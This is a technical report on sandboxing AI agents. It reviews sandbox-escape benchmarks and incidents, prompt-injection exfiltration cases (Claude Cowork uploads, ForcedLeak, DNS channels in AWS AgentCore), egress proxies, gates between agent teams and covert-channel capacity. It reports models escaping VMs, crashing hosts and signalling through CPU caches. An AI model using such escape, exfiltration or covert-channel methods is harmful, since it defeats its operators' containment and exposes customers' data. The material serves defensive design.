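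Those results were out of date within about two months, when the researchers updated the paper with newer models. Claude Mythos Preview solved every scenario in at least one of five attempts. The newer models had 100 million tokens per attempt, forty times the original budget, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Still, the kernel flaws at levels 4 and 5 are now within reach of models. In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped responding, usually because an exploit had crashed it, which would at least draw attention in a real deployment.

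The benchmark shows that models are now likely to find a mistake in a container's configuration. During development, they also escaped by four routes the researchers hadn't planned, two of which used default login details that someone had left in place. The benchmark doesn't measure how likely a model is to escape from a well-configured, fully patched container, because every scenario includes a weakness, and nobody monitored the attempts or tried to stop them. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a VM as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges.

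An ordinary VM may not be enough either. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports a test in which one of the security firm's engineers asked GPT 5.6-Cyber, a model specialised in security work, to break out of the VM he normally used. The first attempt crashed the host through a kernel flaw that had become public a few weeks earlier. After he updated the kernel, the model escaped through flaws in a networking library. The library's developers had already fixed them, but the fixes hadn't yet reached his version of Linux. He then rebuilt the VM software from the latest source code with only the features he needed. After roughly twelve hours of work, the model escaped again with the help of three previously unknown flaws.

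The same model failed to escape from Firecracker, although it crashed the machine through kernel flaws that the latest version of Linux had already fixed. One engineer ran the test on one computer, and he notes that the model might have escaped with more time. The result still supports the case for microVMs. The Stack reports that an OpenAI engineer made that case in a talk on agent sandboxes, preferring microVMs to containers and gVisor. But the crash qualifies the argument in *SideKernel* that a microVM puts the host's kernel out of reach. The worker can't make system calls to that kernel, but the kernel still helps to run the VM, and flaws in the part that does so remain exposed to the worker.

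The wholesaler is still at risk if its workers use a model that wasn't built for hacking, or one that refuses such requests, as many do. GPT-5.2, for example, refused 4 of the 18 scenarios at the outset. But the attacker can use a strong model elsewhere to write the escape program, and then needs the injected worker only to run it. Fast updates therefore matter as much as the choice of sandbox, and Trail of Bits also recommends limiting how long an agent can run.

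MicroVMs on the same host also share its processor. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* describes tests in which agents in separate microVMs exchanged data by timing their use of the processor's cache. Most of the channels OpenAI tested were slow, and the agents had usually received a hint. The channel needs a cooperating program at each end, but only one has to be an injected worker. The other could be any process the attacker controls on the same machine. Most firms can probably fix simpler problems first, though a firm with very sensitive data might give the team that handles it separate hardware.

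### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different type of sandbox in each of its three main agent products, and chose each based on where the work happens and what the user can be expected to judge.

| Product | Where code runs | Sandbox | Files the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Anthropic's servers | gVisor container | A temporary file system for one session |
| Claude Code | The user's computer | Seatbelt or bubblewrap | Can read files generally, can write only in the project folder |
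| Claude Cowork, original design | The user's computer | Full VM | Folders the user shares, plus Claude's settings folder |

The claude.ai design is the easiest to contain because the code never runs on the user's machine and the files disappear after the session. But this also means the agent can't work on the user's own files or resume a job from an earlier session.

Claude Code needs access to the user's files and terminal to do its job. At launch it could read freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. This relied on users being developers who could understand the commands, but even developers approved 93% of the requests. Anthropic then added the sandbox, in which the agent can change files in the project folder without asking and has no network access by default. Permission prompts fell by 84%, which shows that a firmer boundary can also make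 an agent more convenient to use, though the figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox prevented.

In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. They had apparently moved from checking each step to watching for mistakes, so their automatic approvals may not have been careless. Watching this way is harder with several agents at once, and nobody at the wholesaler could do it for twelve workers.

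The flexibility of Claude Code's sandbox is also a weakness, because a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to apply the restrictions. A persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's approval can result in a command running outside the sandbox. The network filter had a separate flaw from October 2025 until Anthropic fixed it in March 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*.

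Cowork serves office workers, who can't be expected to tell a safe terminal command from a destructive one, so Anthropic chose a VM whose limits apply at all times. In the original design, nothing outside the VM could grant an exception. The stronger isolation also kept out the security software that many companies use to monitor their computers.

### Folders, storage and credentials

Each folder that the firm mounts in a sandbox, or makes available from outside, widens what the worker can reach. Cowork can mount a folder in three modes: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. The last mode would stop an agent from deleting a folder of invoices, but presumably not from overwriting each invoice with a false amount. The wholesaler's coding workers need to write to the code repository, but its records workers need no folders because they get their data from the database.

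The sandbox has to check a file's actual location before giving a worker access. An approved folder can contain a link to a file elsewhere on the computer. If the sandbox checks only the link's own location and then follows it, the worker can get a file outside the approved folders. Anthropic advises resolving the link first and then checking the location it leads to.

Some files need protection even inside an approved folder. An agent's configuration files can contain commands that run automatically, often outside the sandbox, so an injected worker that edits one can escape without attacking the sandbox. NVIDIA recommends that no agent be able to change these files, even with the user's approval. Reading these files too early is also dangerous. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code involving code that ran before the user had agreed to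 anything. In the most direct case, a stranger's project folder had a command in its settings, which Claude Code read at start-up, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. The fix was to wait for the user's answer before reading such settings.

Erasing a worker's storage after each task removes anything an attacker has planted there and keeps one job's data away from the next. IBM's second test shows what can happen when storage isn't erased. But a coding worker that starts with empty storage has to download its tools again, and any useful work has to be saved outside the sandbox before the storage is erased. Two of the newer systems make saving that work a separate step. *Sandlock* is designed to hold back a worker's file changes so that someone can preview them before keeping or discarding them, while *Tracekit Box* keeps or discards each changed file individually. The wholesaler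 could keep a fixed, checked image of its coding tools, start every task from a fresh copy, and save only the changed source files, after a review.

Passwords and access keys should stay outside the sandbox. In February 2026, during an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher posing as an attacker persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary set-up steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences detected nothing abnormal because the request came from the user. The company concluded that only a limit on readable files or on outbound traffic would have prevented the transfer.

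A worker can use a credential without holding it. In OpenShell, a supervisor outside the agent's sandbox checks each request and adds the credential to the ones it allows. Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's password store and gives the VM a token with narrow permissions. The token lasts for one session and can be cancelled separately. A worker hijacked by prompt injection can still make any request the token permits, but an attacker who copies the token gets far less access than the user's password would give, and for a shorter time.

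### Where the agent's loop and tools run

The designer has to decide which parts of an agent go inside the sandbox. Besides the code it executes, an agent includes a program called the agent loop, which sends text to the model, reads the reply and calls the next tool. Other programs, called tool servers, connect the agent to things such as a calendar or a database.

Cowork first ran the agent loop inside the VM, so if the VM failed to start, the whole product stopped working and the agent couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the loop to the host but kept running code inside the VM. It judged the loss of security to be minimal, because the VM still limited which files and connections that code could use.

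Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the VM. It now treats them like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which to allow. Inside the VM, the servers were harder to audit and tended to break when the VM's software changed. Some could not work there at all because they had to talk to programs on the host, such as databases. These are good practical reasons, but this move seems riskier than the first. A tool server on the host has whatever access the host gives it. If it can read the whole disk, a compromised agent can use it to read files that the VM was supposed to hide.

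A later discovery showed that Cowork's VM could reach more of the host than the shared folders, which are all that Anthropic's account says is visible. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, researchers at the security company Accomplish AI found that on Macs the VM had the host's file system mounted with write permission, and that only the VM's administrator account was meant to reach it. A flaw in the VM's Linux kernel let an ordinary session become administrator, and the agent could then reach everything the Mac's user could. The researchers estimated that about 500,000 people were exposed.

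The boundary failed because the VM's own kernel enforced it, so an attacker who controlled that kernel could bypass it. Even then, the attacker could not reach a folder that the host never shared with the VM. 9to5Mac reports that the next version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem, but that people who run it locally remain exposed unless they tighten the settings, for example by restricting which files the host shares.

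Researchers at Armadin separately reported that they had run commands as administrator inside Cowork's sandbox on Windows and removed its network limits. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) explains that Anthropic didn't accept this as a security flaw, because the attacker must already be able to run programs on the host. This objection is reasonable for a single user's laptop. It would be weaker on a server shared by several teams of agents, because one team's program could attack another team's sandbox.

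Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent will gain full control of its VM, so they put the supervisor, which holds the rules, credentials and logs, in a second VM. Processor features isolate the two VMs from each other and from the host. The agent's VM has no network connection or disk of its own, so every request has to go through the supervisor. When the prototype ran on a small development board, file performance fell and the delay on short messages rose by less than 15% each, but network capacity fell by half or more. The researchers expect this to matter little for typical agent tasks, which spend most of their time waiting for the model. The design doesn't cover misuse of services that the rules allow, such as e-mail.

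## Restricting outbound network traffic

Cutting off a worker's network connection would stop it from sending data to anyone, but also from looking up orders or answering customers, so the wholesaler has to let some traffic out of its sandboxes and refuse the rest. Willison thinks the routes out are generally the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to remove. That seems right for the wholesaler, which can't do business without the other two parts, strangers' messages and customer records.

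Egress is network traffic that leaves an environment, and NVIDIA lists limits on it among the mandatory controls for agents. These limits stop a worker compromised by prompt injection from sending files to a server the firm hasn't approved. They also stop a program running in the sandbox from contacting the attacker for further commands.

In the usual design, all outbound traffic passes through an egress proxy, a server that checks each request against an allowlist of permitted destinations or actions and refuses everything else.

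### How a request leaves the sandbox

Suppose a customer asks about order 10482, and the replies worker runs a small program called the order tool to fetch the order's status from another of the firm's systems.

The request can go only to the proxy. NVIDIA's OpenShell enforces this with a network namespace, a Linux feature that gives a group of processes its own network connections, separate from the host's. NVIDIA warns that without the namespace, a process could connect directly to the internet and bypass every rule.

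Before a program can connect to the order system, the Domain Name System (DNS) has to translate the system's hostname into an IP address, the number that identifies a machine on a network. The program sends the name to a resolver, and if the resolver doesn't have the address, it forwards the query to a name server chosen by the domain's owner. A lookup can therefore carry a message to an outsider, even if no connection follows. The resolver should resolve only names on the allowlist.

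The proxy then compares the destination and the calling program with the team's rules. In OpenShell, according to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, both must match an entry in the same block of the policy. In one of NVIDIA's example policies, pip, which installs Python packages, can reach the public package index but not GitHub, while GitHub's command-line tool can reach GitHub but not the package index. The proxy identifies a program by getting the location of its file from the kernel, checking which programs started it, and taking a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, rather than relying on the name the program gives itself.

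Checking which program sent a request stops an attacker's own software from using an approved destination. It is less effective against an injected worker that runs the approved program itself, so the proxy also needs to check the request's method (GET for reading, POST for submitting data) and its path, which identifies the resource requested. The proxy decrypts the request, finds a GET for the status of order 10482, and allows it.

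The request has carried no password so far. The proxy now adds the credential for the order system and forwards the request. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a commercial proxy that does this and can use a different credential for each sandbox. Cloudflare compares this method with two others. Storing an access key in the sandbox is simple, but a compromised worker can leak the key. A workload identity token only proves which workload is asking, and the worker exchanges it for a very short-lived access token. This is safer, but many services don't support it. A proxy can work with those services too, but somebody has to intercept all the traffic and write the rules.

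Cloudflare has a commercial interest in this advice, but other research also supports keeping credentials out of the sandbox. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* concludes that restricting the network access of Amazon's code interpreter wasn't enough to protect the credentials inside it. As with Cowork's session token, an injected worker can still make any request the rules allow, so the credential should permit as little as possible.

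The proxy records each request and its decision. Refusals are especially useful for spotting an attack, because a replies worker with a fixed job has no reason to contact an unknown server. The server's response also needs to be checked before the model reads it, since it may contain planted instructions. Anthropic can run this check in the proxies for Claude Code and Cowork, and says that a small, fast model can do it. The check adds delay and will miss some planted instructions.

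### What a filter can see

Filters differ mainly in how much of a request they can read.

| What the filter reads | What it can distinguish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| IP address and port | One machine or service from another | Which of several websites at the same address the worker wants |
| Hostname | One website from another | What the worker does there, and under whose account |
| Full request, after decryption | Method, path, account and content | Whether correctly formatted content is true |

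A rule based on IP addresses works well for a database on the firm's own network but badly for public websites, because large hosting companies serve many unrelated sites from the same addresses and change those addresses often.

Hostnames are more exact, and a filter can usually read them without decrypting anything because a program normally sends the hostname before encryption starts. However, if one company hosts both an approved site and a blocked one, a hostile program can sometimes send the approved hostname and then request the blocked site inside the encrypted connection.

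To read the full request, the proxy has to stand in for the destination. It presents its own certificate to the worker's program, decrypts the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real service. The firm has to configure every sandbox to trust the proxy's certificates. Some programs accept only a specific certificate, so they stop working until somebody exempts them from decryption.

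Decryption also concentrates risk, because customer records, payments and credentials all pass through the proxy in readable form. An attacker who took over the proxy would gain more than from any single worker. The firm has to protect the logs for the same reason. Speed is probably a smaller concern, since Cloudflare runs its proxy on the same machine as the sandbox and describes the added delay as extremely minimal.

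A firm may also wrongly believe it is checking full requests. OpenShell applies rules on method and path only to destinations that the policy marks as using a web protocol. If an entry leaves out that setting, the proxy checks the destination and the program, then passes the data through without inspecting it.

Like the sandbox's other limits, these checks should run outside the worker's control, so that no program it runs can ignore them. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker could get from the agent to the host in 10 of 12 automated security-testing tools. They recommend designing as though the model were malicious.

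### A policy for two teams

The wholesaler could write the following allowlist for its e-mail team (here, the replies worker) and its payments team. The order and supplier numbers in braces are fixed when the task starts, and no worker can change them.

| Team | Program | Destination | Permitted request | Credential the proxy adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail | Order tool | Order system | GET /orders/{order}/status | Can read order status |
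| E-mail | Mail tool | Mail service | POST /orders/{order}/reply | Can send replies but not read the inbox |
| Payments | Accounts tool | Supplier accounts | GET /suppliers/{supplier} | Can read supplier accounts |
| Payments | Queue tool | Payment queue | POST /payments | Can add payments but not change or release them |
| Both | Agent loop | Model provider | POST /messages | The firm's own key, replacing any other |

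The DNS resolver returns IP addresses only for destinations on each team's list, and the proxy blocks any request that doesn't match an entry on that list. The mail service uses the order number to look up the customer's address, so the worker never chooses a recipient.

When the replies worker requests the status of order 10482, the program, destination, method and path all match the first line, so the proxy adds the credential and sends the request on. If the worker asked for order 10483 during the same task, the path would not match and the proxy would refuse. This limits each task to one customer's order, which the worker's login alone could not do.

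Suppose an injected payments worker tries to replace a supplier's bank details. It uses the accounts tool to send a PUT request, the HTTP command for replacing data, to the correct supplier's page. A hostname filter would allow this because the worker has a good reason to contact the supplier accounts. The proxy refuses it because the policy permits only GET requests there. Even if that rule were too loose, the worker's credential would not permit the change.

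In a third case, an intake worker reads a false invoice and reports an amount of 48,000 instead of 4,800. A payments worker submits the larger amount to the payment queue. Every part of the request matches the policy, so the proxy allows it. The firm could add a maximum amount, which would catch some errors, but the proxy cannot check the request against what this supplier is owed, so the clerk who releases the payment has to compare it with the order.

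### The Claude Cowork file uploads

Two days after Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a research preview, the security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. Cowork ran code in a VM that could reach very few outside domains. These included Anthropic's API, through which programs use its models, because Cowork couldn't work without it.

In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property documents, then uploaded a file containing hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork followed the instructions and used the key to upload one of the user's documents to that account, without needing anyone's approval at any step. The document included financial figures and partial social security numbers.

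The demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model. Opus 4.5, which PromptArmor describes as more resistant to injection, also sent out customer records in a separate test. According to PromptArmor, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the same weakness in claude.ai before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it.

According to Anthropic, the proxy let the request through because its destination was an approved domain. The VM's isolation held. The company had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but concluded that an entry is better understood as a grant of capabilities. A program that can reach the API can send text to a model, which Cowork needed, but it can also upload files, and it can do either under any account for which it has a key. Allowing the API's hostname therefore also allowed uploads to a stranger's account.

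The same reasoning applies to almost any large service. If the wholesaler approves a code-hosting site so that a coding worker can download a library, the worker may also be able to publish the wholesaler's source code there under someone else's account. Before adding a destination, the wholesaler should list what a program can do there and permit only the functions the job needs. It should also specify which account the worker can use. In the example policy, the line for the model provider permits messages but not file uploads, and the proxy replaces whatever key the worker supplies so the worker can't use another account.

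Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy inside the VM that intercepts traffic to the API and passes only requests carrying the token issued to that VM, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. The proxy also blocks headers (settings attached to a request) that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere, because a worker that couldn't contact a site directly might otherwise get the server to do it.

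OpenShell replaces the agent's key rather than refusing a request that carries the wrong one. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to limit blast radius from prompt injection* (2026) explains that OpenShell's route to the model removes any credentials the agent supplied and adds the ones the operator configured. If the rules allowed uploads, data meant for an attacker's account would then go to the firm's own account. Both methods keep the data from the attacker, but refusing the request makes the attempt easier to notice.

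Anthropic put its proxy in the VM because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. This is a good reason not to rely on the servers, but a proxy inside the VM is exposed if an attacker gains control of the VM's kernel, as researchers later did in Cowork on Macs. A proxy on the host, outside the VM, should also be able to identify which session a connection comes from, and would be harder to disable.

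The isolation tools Anthropic adopted from others were dependable, but the allowlist proxy it built itself failed. The wholesaler would do better to use an established proxy and focus on the rules.

### Name lookups from a closed sandbox

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, which runs programs for AI agents in Firecracker microVMs. Customers choose one of three network modes. Public mode allows access to the whole internet, and VPC mode connects the interpreter to a private network that the customer controls. AWS originally advertised the third, Sandbox mode, as providing "complete isolation with no external access".

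BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (March 2026) showed that DNS lookups could leave the sandbox even though ordinary connections failed. A lookup for an outside domain reached the name server the researchers had set up for it. Each lookup can carry a little data out in the domain name and bring a little back in the answer. The researchers used many lookups to control the interpreter from outside and copy files from cloud storage.

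An attacker would first have to get code running in the interpreter, but the product is designed to run code, and a prompt injection could influence what that code does. The damage then depended on the interpreter's permissions. A default role in AWS's starter kit could read every storage bucket (a container for files) in the customer's account, along with the account's databases and stored secrets, and even a slow channel is enough to steal a password.

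BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025. AWS reproduced it and deployed a fix on 1 November, but withdrew the fix by mid-November. In December, AWS decided to change the documentation instead. It said publicly that the service was working as expected, because Sandbox mode needs DNS to reach S3, Amazon's file storage service.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the same channel to AWS in November 2025. Unit 42 quotes the revised developer guide, which states that the interpreter "can access Amazon S3 for data operations and perform DNS resolution". AWS's *Resource management* now describes Sandbox mode as giving "limited external network access to AWS services".

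The change in wording matters to anyone who chose permissions based on the earlier promise. Unit 42 observes that users often give a sandboxed interpreter powerful permissions that they would never give one with internet access. AWS was right that S3 needs name lookups, but that didn't require the sandbox to resolve every name on the internet. AWS closed the channel on 15 April 2026, after the disclosure, and lookups for S3 still work.

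Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, tested the modes on 26 April. In Sandbox mode, the interpreter could no longer resolve outside names. It could still resolve them in VPC mode, which AWS had recommended to customers who wanted complete isolation. The test network had no route to the internet, but the restriction did not apply to Amazon's resolver, which would look up any name for it. The outside lookups failed after Gebala added a DNS firewall that allowed only Amazon's own names.

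This was one practitioner's test in one region, and he didn't try to send data through the lookups. It still shows why a private network isn't enough by itself. AWS had told Unit 42 that customers could add the DNS firewall, but a customer who adopted VPC mode and missed that part of the advice would still have had the gap. NVIDIA recommends limiting sandboxes to designated, trusted resolvers. Amazon's resolver would probably count as trusted, so it also needs a list of permitted names.

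Even after the DNS repair, code in sandbox mode could still communicate with the outside through S3. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* found that the interpreter could read and write S3 buckets belonging to other customers, including buckets outside its own organisation. An attacker could therefore send commands and collect the results through their own bucket. As with Cowork, the sandbox allowed access to a whole service when the job needed only one account's part of it.

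Sonrai Security doesn't call this a vulnerability, because AWS documents the access to S3 and can't know which buckets each customer needs. In VPC mode, however, the customer can set a rule on the connection to S3 that permits only certain buckets. AWS's *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check* describes an automatic check for private networking that rates both Public and Sandbox modes as non-compliant.

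### ForcedLeak and the expired domain

An allowlist entry can also become dangerous without anyone editing the list. In 2025, Noma Security found such an entry while investigating Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agents for work with customer records. The flaw, known as ForcedLeak, scored 9.4 out of 10 for severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*.

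The attack began with a public web form for collecting enquiries from potential customers. An attacker could put instructions in an enquiry, and Agentforce might follow them when it later processed the enquiry. The instructions could make Agentforce put customer data in an image's address, so that loading the image would send the data to the image's server.

Salesforce had a defence against this, a Content Security Policy, which tells a browser which sites a page may load material from. One domain on the list had expired and become available to buy but was still approved, according to a Noma statement quoted by Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users. BeyondMachines reports that the researchers registered it for $5. The browser then applied the policy as intended and allowed data to go to a domain that Salesforce no longer controlled.

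ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* dates Noma's report to 28 July 2025, the main fix to 8 September and public disclosure to 25 September. Salesforce took back the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output, which The Hacker News (2025) describes as a way to stop them from sending data to untrusted addresses.

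The new list will need the same maintenance as the old one. A domain can change hands after the firm approves it, so a listed hostname may now belong to someone else. The wholesaler should give each entry an owner and a review date, remove destinations that no worker uses, and renew any of its own domains that remain on a list. Proxy logs can show which entries have gone unused for months.

ForcedLeak also shows that some traffic the worker causes may bypass an egress proxy around it. When a browser loads an image in an agent's answer, the request comes from the employee's computer. The firm's software can remove outside images and links from answers before displaying them. Restricting which sites the browser can load content from gives some further protection, provided that someone keeps the list of allowed sites up to date.

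### Keeping workers useful

Strict allowlists can prevent a worker from doing its job. A coding worker may need a library that nobody expected, and a research worker limited to ten websites would be of little use. NVIDIA acknowledges that agents are used in so many ways that it is difficult to write lists that suit everyone.

Strict lists of allowed destinations hinder some workers more than others, though. The e-mail and payments workers call the same few services every day, so a strict list barely limits them. They also handle the data and money that most need protection. The research worker needs much wider access, but it can't reach the firm's data, so it has less to leak. The wholesaler can let it read most of the public web while keeping tight rules for the other teams, as long as nobody puts confidential details in the questions it receives. Objections to using strict lists for every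 worker are therefore weak reasons not to use them for workers with private data.

For coding workers, the firm can run an internal mirror, its own copy of the software packages and documentation they need, so that they have no reason to contact the public package index. Somebody has to check and update the mirror, and a worker may wait a day for a new version. The mirror should hold a fixed set of packages. If it fetches whatever a worker requests, the worker can leak data by putting it in the name of a nonexistent package, which the mirror will send outside the firm.

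Read-only rules take less work to set up. In NVIDIA's example, a program may use GET and two similar methods at one destination, while the proxy refuses methods that submit, change or delete anything. Cloudflare's proxy can apply such a rule to all of a sandbox's web traffic and log each refusal. These rules protect the destination from changes, but they don't stop leaks, because a GET request can carry private data in its path. They suit a service the firm runs itself or a worker that has nothing confidential to send, but they would be a poor way to give a records worker access to the open web.

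A firm can also change the network rules during a task. Cloudflare describes a sandbox that downloads its software from approved sites at the start and then loses access to them. A coding worker could download its libraries this way before the firm gives it any source code. The downloaded software may still contain an attacker's program, but the connection closes before there is anything to steal. Meta's example of an agent that browses first and opens internal systems later uses the same order for the same reason. The command to close the connection has to come from outside the sandbox, and no worker should be able to reverse it.

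The firm will discover some needs only when the proxy refuses a request. OpenShell can turn a refusal into a proposed rule, and NVIDIA advises that proposals should permit one method and the smallest safe path. Such a rule is much narrower than approving the whole domain, the usual response to a blocked tool. Turning refusals into rules also lets the firm build its lists from real work without having to predict every request.

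But the worker inside the sandbox can write the proposal, including a short summary of its purpose. A worker compromised by prompt injection can write a convincing summary for a harmful rule, so the person approving it should judge the destination, method and path and give the summary little weight. NVIDIA wants a person to approve every exception separately and considers a single approval for repeated use inadequate. That is safer in principle, but frequent requests would soon lead people to approve them carelessly, as seen in Claude Code.

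The wholesaler could reasonably compromise by letting a person approve a narrow rule for one task, after which the proxy deletes it. If the same request comes up every week, somebody can review it properly and add it to the team's permanent list. If a worker runs overnight and nobody is available to approve a request, the proxy should block it, and the job can wait until morning.

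## Controlling what passes between teams

An egress proxy controls what a team sends to the outside world, but the wholesaler's teams also have to send data to each other. The intake team reads invoices and the payments team pays them, so some description of each invoice has to pass between the two. Whoever wrote the invoice has some influence over that description, and the gate between the teams determines how much.

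### How a gate handles a message

Suppose an intake worker has read an invoice and needs to report it. It can't connect to a payments worker directly, so it sends the report to the gate, a small conventional program that runs a series of checks before passing anything on.

The gate first checks who is calling. It uses mutual TLS, a form of the encryption that websites use, in which both sides, rather than only the server, present a certificate and prove that they hold its secret key. The names on the certificates follow SPIFFE, an open standard for naming running software. A name might give the firm, the team and the job ("wholesaler, intake, invoice reader"). The system that issues the certificates first checks which program is requesting one. Each certificate expires quickly, so a thief gets little use from a stolen one.

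Next the gate looks up the combination of sender, recipient and action in the list. The only entry for intake workers and the payments team allows the workers to submit invoice facts. At this step the gate rejects an intake worker's request to change a supplier's bank details, as well as any message from a coding worker.

The gate then compares the content with a schema, a fixed description of the fields a message may contain.

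| Field | Permitted content | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Reference to a stored invoice | The firm assigned this invoice to this worker |
| Supplier | Supplier number | The supplier exists |
| Order | Order number | The order is open and belongs to this supplier |
| Amount | A positive number with two decimals | No more than the order's total |
| Currency | One of four codes | Matches the order |

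The gate rejects any message with an extra field. If a message passes every check, the gate writes a new one from the checked values and discards the original, so nothing hidden in the formatting gets through. The gate also applies a rate limit. If the firm receives about 60 invoices a day, the gate might accept up to 100 and hold the rest for a clerk. It logs every message, including those it rejects.

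All of this should be done by ordinary code rather than a language model. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why a language model makes a poor guard. A guard that refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time still leaves 1% for an attacker to find, and nobody can prove that a model will always apply a policy correctly. The paper also observes that a rule works only at a level where the meaning of an action is visible. For example, it is much easier to tell what a browser agent is doing from the web requests it sends than from its clicks and keystrokes. For the same reason, the wholesaler's gate should handle actions such as "submit invoice facts" rather than copy files between teams' folders.

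### What a genuine worker can still send

If instructions planted in the invoice take over the intake worker, the worker still has its genuine certificate and permissions, so its message passes the gate's first two checks. Those checks do stop the worker from posing as another team, and an investigator can use them to see where the message came from.

Content checks have to provide the rest of the protection. The gate compares the reported amount with the order, so it catches the 4,800 invoice reported as 48,000, which the egress proxy let through. If the supplier delivered half the goods and the worker reports the full 4,800, the amount still matches the order and passes the gate, so somebody has to compare the invoice with the delivery.

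The form of the messages makes a large difference to what an injected worker can do.

| Form | Example | What an injected sender can do | What the firm gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | A summary of the supplier's letter | Give the recipient instructions, or include any data it holds | Nothing |
| Typed fields | Order number, amount, currency | Report false values, or hide a little data in its choice of values | Anything the fields don't cover |
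| Reference the recipient can't open | "Letter 5512" | Point to the wrong document | The recipient's judgement about the content |

Typed fields help only if they are narrow. A "notes" field that accepts any string is free text again, and developers tend to add one when the other fields don't fit.

Passing a reference to a piece of text, instead of the text itself, requires more machinery. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft. Its planner, the part of the agent that chooses each tool call, can use a piece of text without reading it. Suppose a user asks it to send three e-mails to a colleague. The mail tool stores the e-mails and gives the planner only a name for them. The planner passes that name to the messaging tool, and conventional software fills in the text. Instructions in the e-mails can't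 affect the planner's next step because its model never receives the text.

When a job requires a decision based on untrusted text, FIDES has a separate model, which has no tools, read the text and answer in a set form. For example, to decide whether to open the calendar, the planner needs to know only whether an e-mail asks for a meeting. Costa and colleagues rank these forms by how much information they can carry, with yes-or-no answers lowest, then choices from a list, then free text. A yes-or-no answer limits the influence of the untrusted text to one bit of information, but the answer can still be wrong. If the separate model writes a summary instead, an e-mail can instruct it to leave the summary empty.

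For awkward complaints, the wholesaler could have the intake worker pick a category from a list and attach a reference number for the letter. Only a clerk's screen can open the letter. The system has to check the reader's permission each time somebody opens a reference, because otherwise an injected worker could try numbers until it found another customer's letter.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) goes further and makes some values impossible for an agent to invent. In its example, an agent compiles a bibliography from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. Entries fetched from DBLP have a special type that only the fetching function can create, and the function that writes to the file accepts only that type. The agent writes its steps as a program, and a type checker rejects the program before it runs if it would write an entry that the model made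 up. Any agents that the program starts must obey the same rules or stricter ones.

The wholesaler's payments workers already take bank details only from the supplier accounts, and a type checker would enforce that rule even on an injected worker. That worker could still pay the wrong supplier, though only a genuine one. The method also requires the firm to write the whole application in one strict programming language (Haskell, in the prototype), which most firms won't do. A gate that accepts only a supplier number and looks up the bank details itself gives much of the same protection.

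Neat fields can still create a false sense of security, because the number 4,800 looks the same whether it came from the firm's own accounts or a stranger's invoice. Anthropic warns against trusting a worker's output because it came from "us", and the warning applies especially to output this tidy. FIDES marks a yes-or-no answer about an untrusted e-mail as both "untrusted" and "yes or no", so a rule can accept it for opening the calendar and refuse it for anything more serious. The wholesaler's gate should likewise mark the amount as a claim from an outside document, so the clerk who releases the payment knows it needs checking.

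### The confinement problem

A gate can let false information in and secrets out. Butler Lampson's 1973 paper *A Note on the Confinement Problem* describes the difficulty of running a program on private data while making sure it doesn't pass the data to anyone else. Cutting the program's obvious connections isn't enough, since it usually has some legitimate reason to communicate. In Lampson's example, a service that sends its owner a bill for each customer could encode the customer's secrets in the bill. He also described covert channels, which were never intended for communication, such as a program's effect on how busy the computer is. The processor-cache signals between OpenAI's agents are a modern example.

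At the wholesaler, the requests that coding workers send to the research worker deserve the most attention, because the research worker can reach the web. Suppose an injected coding worker finds a 240-bit access key left in the source code, and the attacker can see what the research worker looks up. If requests are free text, the coding worker can leak the whole key in a single request, because the key fits into 40 ordinary characters.

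Now suppose the gate accepts only one field, which names one of four manuals. Each request then carries at most

log₂ 4 = 2 bits,

and the key takes 240 ÷ 2 = 120 requests.

This counts only the content of the field. If the worker can also choose when to send each request, and the attacker can tell eight different moments apart, the timing adds log₂ 8 = 3 bits. At 5 bits per request, 48 requests are enough. The order of requests can carry information too. A worker with 20 different pages to look up can request them in 20! orders, so its choice of order carries log₂ 20! ≈ 61 bits.

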